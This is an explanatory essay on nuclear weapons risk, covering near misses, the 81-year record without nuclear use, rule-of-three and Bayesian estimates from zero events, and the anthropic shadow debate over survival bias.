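# Nuclear near misses and what a record without catastrophe can show about future risk

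## Nuclear weapons, nuclear security and the record since 1945

A nuclear weapon is a bomb or missile warhead that gets its explosive energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei (fission) and, in most modern designs, also from fusing light ones (fusion). The United States dropped two on Japan in 1945, one on Hiroshima on 6 August and one on Nagasaki on 9 August. No state has exploded one in war since. There is no known case of a terrorist group setting one off, or of a weapon producing a nuclear explosion by accident.

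*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis and Pelopidas, 2014), a study for the London institute Chatham House, concludes from declassified documents and interviews that miscalculation or error nearly led to nuclear use a number of times, and that the world was lucky. Many people instead take the history since 1945 as proof that the weapons are under control. The study describes this belief as especially common in nuclear-armed countries, where people attribute that control to the fear of retaliation. The two sides disagree about how much a record without catastrophe should reassure anyone, and about whether the near misses make it more or less reassuring.

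Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that nine states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use and 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. The United States and Russia own almost 86% of the total. The total is still falling only because those two countries are dismantling retired warheads. The estimated number of warheads in military stockpiles rose by about 130 in a year, partly because of a reassessment of Russia's stockpile. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

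### Two meanings of "nuclear security"

The phrase "nuclear security" has a narrower meaning in official use than in everyday speech. The official definition comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear technology. Its *Objective and Essential Elements of a State’s Nuclear Security Regime* defines nuclear security as the prevention and detection of, and response to, criminal or intentional unauthorised acts involving nuclear or other radioactive material and the places that hold it. Elsewhere the IAEA lists these acts as theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and illegal transfer. The definition depends on intent, so a reactor fire caused by bad wiring is a problem of nuclear safety but would be one of nuclear security if somebody had lit it. For material under regulatory control, the guidance covers only civil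 uses unless a government chooses to go further, so by default it excludes warheads in military custody.

In the broad sense, nuclear security means preventing any nuclear explosion or war. The US agency that designs, produces and dismantles warheads is called the National Nuclear Security Administration, and much of that work has little to do with preventing theft. The US military uses the word "surety" to cover safety, security and control together. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* sets the standard that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it and never otherwise.

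Nuclear security can improve in the narrow sense while worsening in the wide one. This would happen if a country doubled the guard at every research reactor in the same year that its relations with a nuclear-armed neighbour collapsed.

### Four routes to disaster

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 scenarios in which a war between states could turn nuclear. Grouping the possibilities by cause, and including terrorism and accidents even when they don't lead to war, gives four routes.

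In a **deliberate attack**, a government that knows it is not under nuclear attack decides to strike first, as the United States did in 1945. Baum and colleagues expect such a decision to grow out of a direct conventional war, a proxy war or a severe crisis. The government may escalate to that point intentionally or unintentionally. For instance, an opponent's conventional campaign may happen to threaten the government's nuclear forces, making it fear losing them before it can use them. NATO ships hunting submarines off northern Norway could have put the Soviet Union in that position. Even if neither side wanted a nuclear war, the attack is still deliberate because the government decides to strike first.

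An **inadvertent nuclear war** begins through error, false alarm or misjudgement, without a decision to strike first. Typically, leaders wrongly believe that enemy missiles are already on their way and launch what they think is a retaliation. They may have mistaken a military exercise or a scientific rocket for an attack, or a technician's mistake or a faulty component in the warning system may have caused a false alarm. Deterrence gives little protection against this kind of war, because the leaders who launch think that it has already failed.

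**Accidental or unauthorised detonation.** A weapon may go off in a crash or a fire, or someone with access to it but no authority may set it off. Designers can add switches to prevent this, but Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that every added safety device is one more part that might fail when the President wants the weapon to work. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops the safety components of American warheads, reports that the US Army resisted an extra switch for this reason in the late 1950s.

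**Theft or sabotage by non-state actors.** The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) treats the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material as one of the most effective barriers to a terrorist bomb. Existing groups would struggle to make plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so they would probably have to obtain a state's weapon or material. Every theft of such material whose method is known involved insiders, meaning people with authorised access to a site who steal, sabotage or help others to do so. Sabotage of a reactor or storage site can spread radioactivity without a nuclear explosion.

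One of these routes can lead to another. If a stolen bomb exploded in a capital city, or one state's weapon went off by accident on another's soil, the victim might mistake it for an enemy attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons. Terrorism or an accident could therefore start an inadvertent nuclear war.

### Early warning and high alert

The inadvertent route exists largely because nuclear forces can act so quickly. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches and radars track the missiles in flight, so a government can learn of an attack before the first warhead lands. Some governments want the option of launching their own missiles in that interval. Land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions the enemy knows, and Kristensen and Korda point out that one incoming missile with several independently aimed warheads could destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. Russia and the United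 States have insisted for decades that they must keep missiles on high alert to avoid losing them this way, and China is developing a similar posture.

High alert means crews could launch within minutes, according to Al Jazeera's *Nuclear risks rise as powers expand and modernise arsenals*. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, just over half of all those deployed, are on high alert, and nearly all of them are Russian or American.

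Baum and colleagues describe an American procedure with three stages, and an alarm can be dismissed at any of them. An alarm automatically triggers a Missile Display Conference. If the officers there cannot dismiss it, they pass it to a Threat Assessment Conference, which can pass it to a Missile Attack Conference, where the President and the Secretary of Defense are briefed. A decision on whether to launch comes only after that briefing. Baum and colleagues believe that Russia has a similar process.

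There is little time for all this. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. Detection, the conferences and the transmission of an order all take up part of that time, which may leave the leader a few minutes to decide. Lewis and Pelopidas argue that leaders may have to respond too quickly to make a fully informed decision, using data from systems that can produce errors.

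High alert is meant to discourage a deliberate attack, since an attacker cannot count on destroying the missiles on the ground, but it also makes a mistaken launch more likely. Baum and colleagues conclude that the best alert level depends on which of these two events is more probable. Neither probability has ever been easy to estimate, and the main evidence is the historical record.

### Three zero-event records

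A zero-event record is a period of observation in which a particular disaster did not happen. There are three such records for nuclear weapons, and the exact wording of each matters.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The National Academies write that none has "been detonated in conflict", and Lewis and Pelopidas write of "violent conflict". Both phrases exclude threats and the more than two thousand test explosions that states have carried out. The count of zero also depends on starting after Nagasaki. Baum and colleagues count from the invention of the weapon and get one nuclear war in 72 years. They reject that frequency as a guide to the present, partly because in 1945 only one country had the bomb and it could use it without fear of nuclear retaliation. That is a good reason to start the count after Nagasaki.

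No known accident has made a weapon explode with a nuclear yield. The US Defense Department's report on accidents makes a narrower claim, which covers only US weapons. It denies "even a partial inadvertent U.S. nuclear detonation", in a sentence reproduced in Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013). For American safety purposes, a nuclear detonation is a release of energy from fission or fusion greater than that of four pounds of TNT. A warhead also contains chemical explosive, which must go off at many points at once to squeeze the nuclear core evenly. According to Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps*, if a crash or fire sets it off at only one point, the device blows apart and may scatter its radioactive material, but no nuclear explosion follows. There have been several chemical explosions in accidents, and they account for all the "detonations"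 in the American accident summaries.

Weaver and Baum and colleagues both state the record for all countries, and nobody has produced a counterexample. But the evidence is mostly American, and the record covers only known accidents. A blast equal to a few pounds of TNT on a closed base in a secretive state might never have come to light. The number of accidents can also mislead. In early weapons, the nuclear material stayed apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use, so many of the crashes of the 1950s could not have caused a nuclear explosion. Designers began sealing the material inside warheads only late in that decade. Counting the earlier crashes as tests that the weapons passed makes the safety record look better than it was.

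*There has been no known terrorist nuclear explosion.* A nuclear explosion in a city would be impossible to hide, but the number of attempts may remain hidden. The National Academies describe how the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear weapons and how al-Qaeda pursued them as far as tests with conventional explosives. The record also covers only explosions, so it leaves out thefts of weapons-usable material and the dangerous radioactive source that Chechen militants once left in a Moscow park as a warning.

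### Annual probability and how it compounds

The risk compatible with these records is usually expressed as an annual probability, the chance that the event happens at least once in a given year. The definition uses "at least once" because a first nuclear use would change the odds of a second, as Scouras (2021) observes in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, so an expected number of attacks per decade makes little sense.

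Small annual probabilities add up to large ones. Suppose that the annual probability of nuclear war is 1%. The chance of getting through one year without it is then 0.99, the chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance of getting through a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The probability of at least one nuclear war in the century is therefore about 63%. Baum and colleagues reach almost the same figure with the formula 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the average number of events per year and t is the number of years. The same annual risk gives a probability of just under 10% over a decade, so a government that held office for ten years would most likely see no nuclear war and might well conclude that there was no risk.

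The calculation assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the annual probability is the same every year. Under that assumption, as Scouras notes, any annual risk above zero brings the cumulative probability arbitrarily close to 100% given enough time. The conclusion can fail if the hazard changes. For example, if the annual probability started at 1% and halved every year, the cumulative probability would stay below 2%. Nobody claims that nuclear risk is falling that fast or thinks that it is constant. Baum and colleagues argue that it rises in a crisis, when some kinds of false alarm are more frequent and commanders are more likely to believe them. A long-run average may therefore combine many years of low risk with a few weeks of very high risk.

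### What counts as a near miss

A near miss is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but did not. People often describe near misses as disasters that only luck averted, which assumes a disputed explanation of why they were averted. Suppose an officer sees an alarm, judges it false and does not pass it on. One observer will say the world was lucky that this officer was on duty, since a colleague on the next shift might have reported an attack. Another will say that armed forces put a trained person at that desk to catch false alarms, and that the person caught one. If the definition includes luck, an event can be listed only after someone has agreed with the first observer, and the finished list will then seem to prove that the world has been lucky. Requiring that a safeguard worked would likewise assume that the second observer is right.

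Deciding what counts as "a real chance" takes judgement, and specialists disagree. Lewis and Pelopidas hold that individuals, often acting against protocol, prevented disaster on several occasions. Baum and colleagues contrast this with the view of the French analyst Bruno Tertrais, who argued in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War has come close to nuclear war. Baum's team collected 60 historical incidents, including the war of 1945 itself, but declined to score how close any of them came. The list is also incomplete. Scouras points out that what may be the most serious case, on a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, became public only in 2002, and he presumes that others are still unknown.

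In the 1960s, American weapon designers faced the problem of judging risk from a record without catastrophe. Bombs had been through crashes and fires without a nuclear explosion, and the military assured the public that the chances of one were "so remote that they can be ruled out completely". Then Sandia set up a safety department, whose engineers concluded, in Weaver's account, that too few weapons had been in accidents to calculate the risk meaningfully. They began to test components in fires and other abnormal conditions instead. Circuit boards melted and shorted, and switches that were supposed to keep current away from the detonators closed under impact. The tests did not prove that any particular bomb would have exploded, but they showed that the military's confidence was not justified by what anyone knew about the hardware.

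Weaver quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that in Russian roulette "the fact that the first shot got off safely is little comfort". The comparison fits a risk that stays the same each time, but Sandia's engineers learned and redesigned the weapons, which changed the odds. Yet even if the annual probability of nuclear war were a constant 1%, the chance of going 81 years without one would be about 44%. How much, then, should the clean record reassure us? When an alarm or an accident stops short of disaster, is that evidence that a safeguard will work again, or that the danger will return?

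## What statistics can infer from zero events

One way to judge the record is to ask how high the annual probability of a catastrophe could have been before 81 years without one would be surprising. Statisticians worked out the standard answer for doctors, who often have to assess a drug or operation that has not yet harmed anyone. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) presents it as the rule of three: after n trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on its probability per trial is about 3/n.

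### The rule of three

Suppose that an event has the same probability p in every trial, and that the outcome of one trial has no effect on the others. The chance of no event is 1 − p in one trial and (1 − p)ⁿ in n trials. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper limit is the value of p that would leave a clean record only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) derives the rule from this equation in two steps. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. The approximation is close even for short records. For 20 trials it gives 15%, while the exact limit is 14% (Eypasch et al., 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*).

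If each year since August 1945 counts as one trial, n is 81, and the upper limit on the annual probability of nuclear use in war is 3/81, or about 3.7%. The exact equation gives 3.6%.

This figure is an upper bound on the annual probability of nuclear war, not an estimate of it. It is the highest value at which a clean record would still have at least a 5% chance, and the 5% threshold is only a convention. At that value, the chance of nuclear war in any 81 years would be 95%, but the risk could have been that high and we could have been lucky. The value that best fits the record is zero, but *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) warns against treating a zero count as proof of zero probability. Even if the annual probability were 0.5%, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be 67%.

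The limit also depends heavily on the length of the record. Eypasch's team applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a damaged blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations. They were highest for the surgeons who had operated on the fewest people, whose work was not necessarily more dangerous.

Using an upper limit as an estimate can make a danger look smaller than it is, though people often choose one because it seems cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes how Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. Taking that limit as the actual rate gives a 1.8%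 chance that the baby had the disorder. The parents and doctors needed a best estimate, which gives 5.3%. The upper limit overstated the risk of a false positive, which made the disorder seem about three times less likely.

Something similar could happen with nuclear alert levels. A planner who, to be safe, assumed a 3.7% annual probability of deliberate attack would have a reason to keep the missiles on high alert, which would increase the risk of inadvertent war.

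*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several limits compounds their pessimism. In the 81 years since Nagasaki there has been no deliberate nuclear attack and no inadvertent nuclear war, so the rule gives a limit of 3.7% a year for each. Adding the two limits gives 7.4%, but applying the rule to both kinds of event together still gives 3.7%.

### Laplace, Jeffreys and the choice of a prior

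Statisticians often use Bayesian methods to get a single best estimate of p. They start with a prior, a set of weights on the possible values of p chosen before looking at the record. Following Bayes's theorem, they multiply each weight by the probability of the record if that value of p were correct, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. The new weights are called the posterior.

The French mathematician Laplace used a uniform prior, which gives every value of p between 0 and 1 the same weight. This leads to his rule of succession, which says that after r events in n trials, the probability of an event in the next trial is (r + 1)/(n + 2). With no nuclear war in 81 years, the probability of one in the next year is 1/83, or about 1.2%. The prior named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys puts more weight near 0 and 1. It changes the formula to (r + 0.5)/(n + 1), which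 gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%.

The data are the same in both cases, so why is one answer twice the other? Both priors belong to a family called beta distributions, which have two parameters, a and b. Winkler and colleagues explain that such a prior works like imaginary past data, as if someone had already seen a events in a + b trials. After r events in n real trials, the mean of the posterior is

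(a + r)/(a + b + n)

When no events have occurred, r is zero and the numerator is just a, which comes entirely from the prior. Eighty-one years without nuclear war have made the denominator large. Laplace's prior in effect adds one imaginary year with a war and one without, and Jeffreys's adds half of each.

Statisticians use both priors to express ignorance, and for most problems the choice between them hardly matters. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) gives a rough rule that the prior can have a strong influence if the true probability is about 1/n or smaller. For the nuclear record 1/n is 1.2%, so the prior can strongly influence the estimate across most of the range that specialists argue about.

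Neither prior describes what anybody believed about nuclear war, because both put half their weight on values of p above 50% and imply a 50% chance of war in the first year. That is why *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* says the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events.

Counting in years is also somewhat arbitrary. With days as the trials, Laplace's prior would have given the world only a 1 in 366 chance of getting through the first year. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, propose a correction for events spread over time, which puts the chance of an event in the coming year at 1 in 82. The correction barely changes the estimate after such a long record.

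A different idea of ignorance changes the estimate far more. In *A Natural Law of Succession*, Ristad (1995) treats a sequence in which only one outcome ever appears as no less likely in advance than a sequence in which both do. He presents this as a general way to predict the next outcome from past counts, with sunrises as one example. Applied to 81 years without an event, his formula gives about 0.03% a year, a fortieth of Laplace's answer. The physicist Ivan Aničin, by contrast, insists in *Late-Night Thoughts About the Significance of a Small Count* that the uniform prior is the only correct one for counts of particle events. Winkler's team thinks no such default is safe when the count is zero, and the spread of answers here supports them.

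Laplace calculated from five thousand years of recorded sunrises that the chance of the sun failing to rise the next day was about 1 in 1.8 million. Ristad reports that Laplace immediately added that anyone who knew why the sun rises would be far more confident that it would.

A medical example that Winkler and colleagues take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand shows how much such knowledge can change the answer. Radiologists knew that an old contrast agent caused a serious reaction in 1.5 patients per 1,000. A new one had caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new one was less than five times as dangerous, and got an upper limit of 0.11%.

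Nuclear war has no equivalent of the old contrast agent, so any prior for it rests on judgement. One response is to set only a few bounds on the prior and work with a range of answers, as *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) does for events that engineers have never observed in a mission. Another is to choose a handful of candidate values and show how the record affects each one.

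### Three hypotheses about the annual probability

An observer in 1945 might have considered three hypotheses, that the annual probability of nuclear war is 0.1%, 1% or 3%. With no reason to trust one more than another, the observer would give each a weight of one third. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 0.999⁸¹ on the first hypothesis, 0.99⁸¹ on the second and 0.97⁸¹ on the third. Multiplying each chance by one third and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the weights after those 81 years.

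| Annual probability | Weight in 1945 | Chance of 81 quiet years | Weight in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% | 92% | 64% |
| 1% | 33% | 44% | 31% |
| 3% | 33% | 8% | 6% |

The observer's average estimate of the annual probability falls from about 1.4% to about 0.5%, so the record does provide some evidence about the risk. Someone who started out undecided between these hypotheses should now be much less worried and consider 3% unlikely.

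Much higher risks fit the record even less well. If the annual probability had been 10%, the chance of 81 years without a catastrophe would have been about 1 in 5,000. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman likewise cites this record as a reason to treat 10% a year as a likely upper bound.

But the record does little to distinguish between the lower values. Eighty-one years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1% as they are if it is 1%. An observer who initially thought 1% ten times more plausible than 0.1% would still think it nearly five times more plausible. The difference matters because a 1% annual risk adds up to a 63% chance of war over a century, compared with less than 10% for a 0.1% annual risk.

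Waiting will not settle the question soon. To find how many event-free trials it takes to bring the 95% limit down to some value ε, *Practical Boundary Degeneracy* solves the same equation for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

Lowering the upper limit on the risk of nuclear war to 1% a year would require 299 years without one, which means waiting until 2244. A limit of 0.1% a year would require about 3,000 years, so a record long enough today would have to have begun around 970 BC. Ten more years without nuclear war would lower today's limit from 3.7% to 3.3%.

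This is why arguments for a minimum level of risk have to be based on something other than the number of years without a nuclear war. Hellman thinks that 0.1% a year is probably too low. He argues that a thousand years at the present rate would include about 15 crises like the one over Cuba in 1962, and that at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war. Even a 5% chance of war in each crisis would make that likely. The 5% has to come from studying what happened in the crises rather than from the clean record, just as engineers use near misses to estimate the risk of an accident that has never occurred.

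### Are years independent trials?

The mathematics comes from settings where trials are fairly separate, such as surgery, where one patient's outcome has little effect on the next patient's. Consecutive years of world politics are much more closely connected because the same leaders, missiles and rivalries carry over. A crisis that ends peacefully may also change the later risk, either by frightening both governments into caution or by convincing one of them that threats work.

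If most of the danger comes in crises, there may have been far fewer than 81 real tests. Hellman counts only one major crisis, the Cuban one, in the 66 years he considers. For a single trial the equation becomes 1 − p = 0.05, so the upper limit on p is 95%. The peaceful end of the Cuban crisis is therefore compatible with almost any probability that the next such crisis will escalate. Laplace's rule would give one in three, but after a single trial that estimate comes almost entirely from the prior.

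The calculations also assume that someone would have survived to record a war. This assumption is harder to defend for the largest wars than for a single bomb.

### When the hazard changes

All of the estimates so far assume a constant hazard. But Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years he considered, although it made up 0.13% of the time. That would make it about 80 times as dangerous as an average month.

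He uses a constant hazard anyway, on the grounds that we have little or no idea when the next dangerous month will come. This is reasonable for a forecast over several decades if crises remain about as frequent and as dangerous as before. It is much less useful for forecasting next year, especially if a crisis has already begun.

Part of the rule of three holds even if the annual probability varied. The limit of 3.7% still applies to the average over the 81 years, because for any given average, a varying risk makes a record without events less likely than a constant one does. But if the probability can vary, a limit on the past average does not limit the future risk.

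If the annual probability of nuclear war had started at 3% after 1945 and halved every 20 years, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war would have been about 43%. With a constant annual probability of 1%, it would have been 44%, so we cannot use the record to distinguish between the two cases. Yet the annual probability now would be about 0.2% in the first case and 1% in the second.

If the same 81 probabilities run in reverse order, so that the risk starts at about 0.2% and climbs to 3%, the chance of a clean record is the same, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. The number of quiet years therefore gives no information about whether the danger has been falling or rising. Someone who knew only that number could defend a forecast of either 0.2% or 3% for next year.

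Several factors that might affect the hazard have changed. Nuclear weapons have spread from one country to nine, missiles have shortened the time for a decision, and New START has expired. But designers have made American warheads safer, and many of the warheads that existed at the height of the Cold War are gone. The net effect of these changes isn't obvious, and any forecast from the 81-year average assumes that they roughly cancel out.

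### Where to start counting

An analyst who worries about these changes can leave out the years least like the present. Hellman starts in 1955, which he takes as the beginning of nuclear deterrence, and says a slightly earlier or later date would not change his argument. *Time to nuclear Armageddon* counts from the first Soviet test in 1949, after which two states had the bomb. Someone who thinks the end of the Soviet Union in 1991 completely changed the risk might start counting then.

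| Start | Quiet years to 2026 | Rule of three | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945, after Nagasaki | 81 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1949, first Soviet test | 77 | 3.9% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1955, Hellman's date | 71 | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 1991, end of the Soviet Union | 35 | 8.6% | 2.7% | 1.4% |

Hellman is right that moving the start by a few years makes little difference, but starting in 1991 more than doubles every figure. Using only the years most like the present leaves a shorter record, which is weaker evidence, so the estimates rise even though the world did not become more dangerous that year. Extending the record back to include 1945, with its one nuclear war, would raise Laplace's estimate to 2/84, or about 2.4%.

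### Does the long peace show that the risk has fallen?

Many defenders of nuclear deterrence would reject the comparison with a run of lucky coin tosses. They would attribute the peace to the lessons governments learned from the early crises and to the fear of retaliation, and conclude that the annual probability of nuclear war must now be well below its average since 1945. Hellman illustrates the disagreement with the views of two former US defence secretaries. James Schlesinger said that the country would have to depend on nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", while Robert McNamara, who held the office during the Cuban missile crisis, thought that relying on it indefinitely would "destroy nations".

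The length of the peace cannot show whether the hazard is falling or rising, since either could explain it equally well. The plausibility of deterrence as a cause does not settle the question either. Steward (2017), writing as a student at the US Air War College, points out that weaker countries started more than a third of the major conflicts of the twentieth century, and asks whether nuclear deterrence could fail as conventional deterrence often has. A defender of deterrence can fairly reply that leaders fear losing their cities to nuclear weapons more than they fear losing a war. But that reply applies only to deliberate attack, since deterrence gives little protection against inadvertent war.

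Other evidence could support the claim that the hazard has fallen. If governments have learned, serious crises between nuclear-armed states should have become rarer, and those that occurred should have stopped at an earlier stage. False alarms should reach fewer senior officials before somebody dismisses them. Archives might show leaders turning down a military option because they feared nuclear retaliation, or following a procedure they had adopted because of an earlier scare. To assess the risk of accidental detonation, engineers can burn and crush the new components and compare them with the old ones.

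Some of this evidence exists, but it is hard to read as a trend. The Soviet submarine incident of 1962 was not publicly known for forty years. If other governments keep their secrets as long, a low count of near misses since the 1990s may mean only that the records are still secret. A fair comparison would need records about equally complete for both periods, and most nuclear-armed states have no such public record. The case for learning is therefore strongest for American weapon design, where engineers can test the hardware. It is much weaker for decisions in a crisis, because the few known cases are old and specialists still disagree about why they ended safely.

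## Whether survival biases the evidence

A war that killed everyone would leave no one to record it. Some researchers conclude that people looking back will always find a past free of disasters that kill everyone, however dangerous their situation is. They call this an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave observers. The rule of three and Laplace's rule treat the 81 quiet years as a result that could have come out differently, so if these researchers are right, both rules underestimate how likely the worst wars are.

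### The anthropic shadow

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, made this claim about cosmic disasters such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. They think the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years gives a false sense of security about how rare such events are. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, anyone able to consider the question would be living somewhere that had been lucky so far.

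*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) presents a simple model of the idea, using a volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people. Such an eruption occurs in a given period with probability P, and if it does, humanity survives with probability Q. In the paper's example, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1.

Picture 100 planets with these odds. Fifty have no eruption. The other fifty have one, and people survive on five of them. That leaves 55 inhabited planets, of which only five have an eruption in their past, so the survivors see a rate of one in 11 when the true rate is one in two. In general, the proportion of survivors with an eruption behind them is

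PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Dividing P by this proportion gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter, (1 − P + PQ)/Q. Here it is 5.5, and they say the actual probability is 5.5 times the initial estimate. The parameter grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

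"Anthropic Shadow" uses its title term for disasters too severe and too recent for any observer to find in the past. It suggests that the lack of large, recent impact craters on Earth may be a sign of this effect. If a 100-kilometre object had struck within the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater, so it argues that the absence of such a crater doesn't show that these objects are rare.

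### Why the two effects cancel

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow is irrelevant to estimating risk. He says that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that we could not easily have had different evidence.

Thomas extends the model to many generations, with a chance P of an eruption before each one. Jack lives in a late generation and knows Q. The geological record shows him how often eruptions have happened, and none was fatal. Thomas thinks Jack should simply take the observed frequency as a good estimate of P if the record is long enough.

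He argues that survival affects the estimate of P in two ways that cancel out. Long survival is more likely if eruptions are rare, so it is evidence for a low P. But histories with many eruptions tend to end early, so given that Jack's ancestors survived, there were probably fewer eruptions than P would normally produce. Taken alone, this second effect would mean that the observed frequency understates P.

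Suppose, for example, that Q is 0.1, there has been one eruption in eleven generations, and Jack is deciding whether P is 1/2 or 1/11.

| | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 | Which value it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving all 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | 1/2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

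The second row shows the anthropic shadow. One eruption in 11 generations is typical of survivors on a planet where P is 1/2, but hardly anyone on such a planet survives that long. Jack would get the same final odds, 72 to 1, if he tossed a coin 11 times, saw one head and asked whether its chance of heads was 1/2 or 1/11.

Thomas explains the match with a story about a dog. Jacob tosses a coin to measure its bias while his dog Gemma watches. Each time the coin lands heads, there is a known chance that she barks, but she stays silent throughout. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence, because the chance that she stays silent through, say, four heads is the same whatever the bias. Eruptions correspond to heads and extinction to a bark. Once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, he learns nothing more about P from the fact that none was fatal.

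Ćirković and colleagues' own formula for a series of disasters has the same property. They start from a uniform prior and multiply the probability of the observed number of disasters by the probability of surviving them all. The resulting average estimate of the rate is the one Laplace's rule gives, with no correction for survival. The factor of 5.5 correctly compares P with the frequency that survivors should expect to see if they already know P, but Jack knows the frequency and wants to find P.

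### Nets, centenarians and Martians

Thomas thinks two misleading analogies make the anthropic shadow seem convincing despite this simple algebra. In one, Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Her catch is little evidence of how many smaller fish are in the pond, because she couldn't have caught any. Jack may seem to be in the same position, because he couldn't have found a fatal eruption in his past.

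Once Sarah knows how big the holes in her net are, she learns nothing more about small fish from the size of the fish she caught. We naturally assume that the size of the holes has nothing to do with what lives in the pond. But if someone had designed the net to catch every fish there, the big holes would be strong evidence that the pond had no small fish, even though Sarah still couldn't have caught one. Jack's case is like this second version, because whether a late generation exists depends on how often fatal eruptions happen.

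The other analogy is with survivorship bias. David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is weak evidence for the diet, because he would have found some centenarians even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have good evidence for the diet. So whether a group of survivors is informative depends on how the group was picked.

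That leaves one difference between Jack and Jacob, which is that Jacob would exist whether or not the dog barked. Thomas introduces Jill, a Martian who lives at the same time as Jack, on a planet with no risk of extinction. She studies the Earth's history and would have been alive to record a fatal eruption there. Nobody would tell her to ignore the Earth's long survival. Jack knows the same history, value of Q and facts about both planets, so Thomas sees no reason for him to reach a different estimate.

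Thomas uses the same argument against a 2019 estimate of humanity's natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. They worried that our 200,000-year history might be uninformative if a species needs that long to produce anyone who can study its past. He replies that reaching that stage is evidence of a low extinction rate. On their model, the 200,000 years support an annual rate of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a rate of 7 in 100,000, and he finds this ratio needs no correction.

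Tegmark and Bostrom had tried to avoid the shadow by using the Earth's age. If cosmic sterilisations were frequent, they argued, most civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, late enough for them to reject an average interval below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence. Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that this works only for disasters that could stop a habitable planet from forming as easily as destroy it later. Asteroid impacts don't meet that condition, because an asteroid can't hit a planet that hasn't formed. Their method suits vacuum decay better, but if Thomas is right, they didn't need it. The rule of three, applied to 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay here, gives a minimum average interval of about 4.5 billion years, which is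 more reassuring than their 2.5 billion.

### Self-locating evidence

Jack knows one thing that Jill doesn't, which is that he is Jack. Philosophers call this self-locating evidence, meaning information about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world contains. Thomas argues that someone who knew everything Jack and Jill both know, but not which of them they were, should consider "I am Jack" and "I am Jill" equally likely whatever the value of P. Learning which one they were would then give them no evidence about eruptions.

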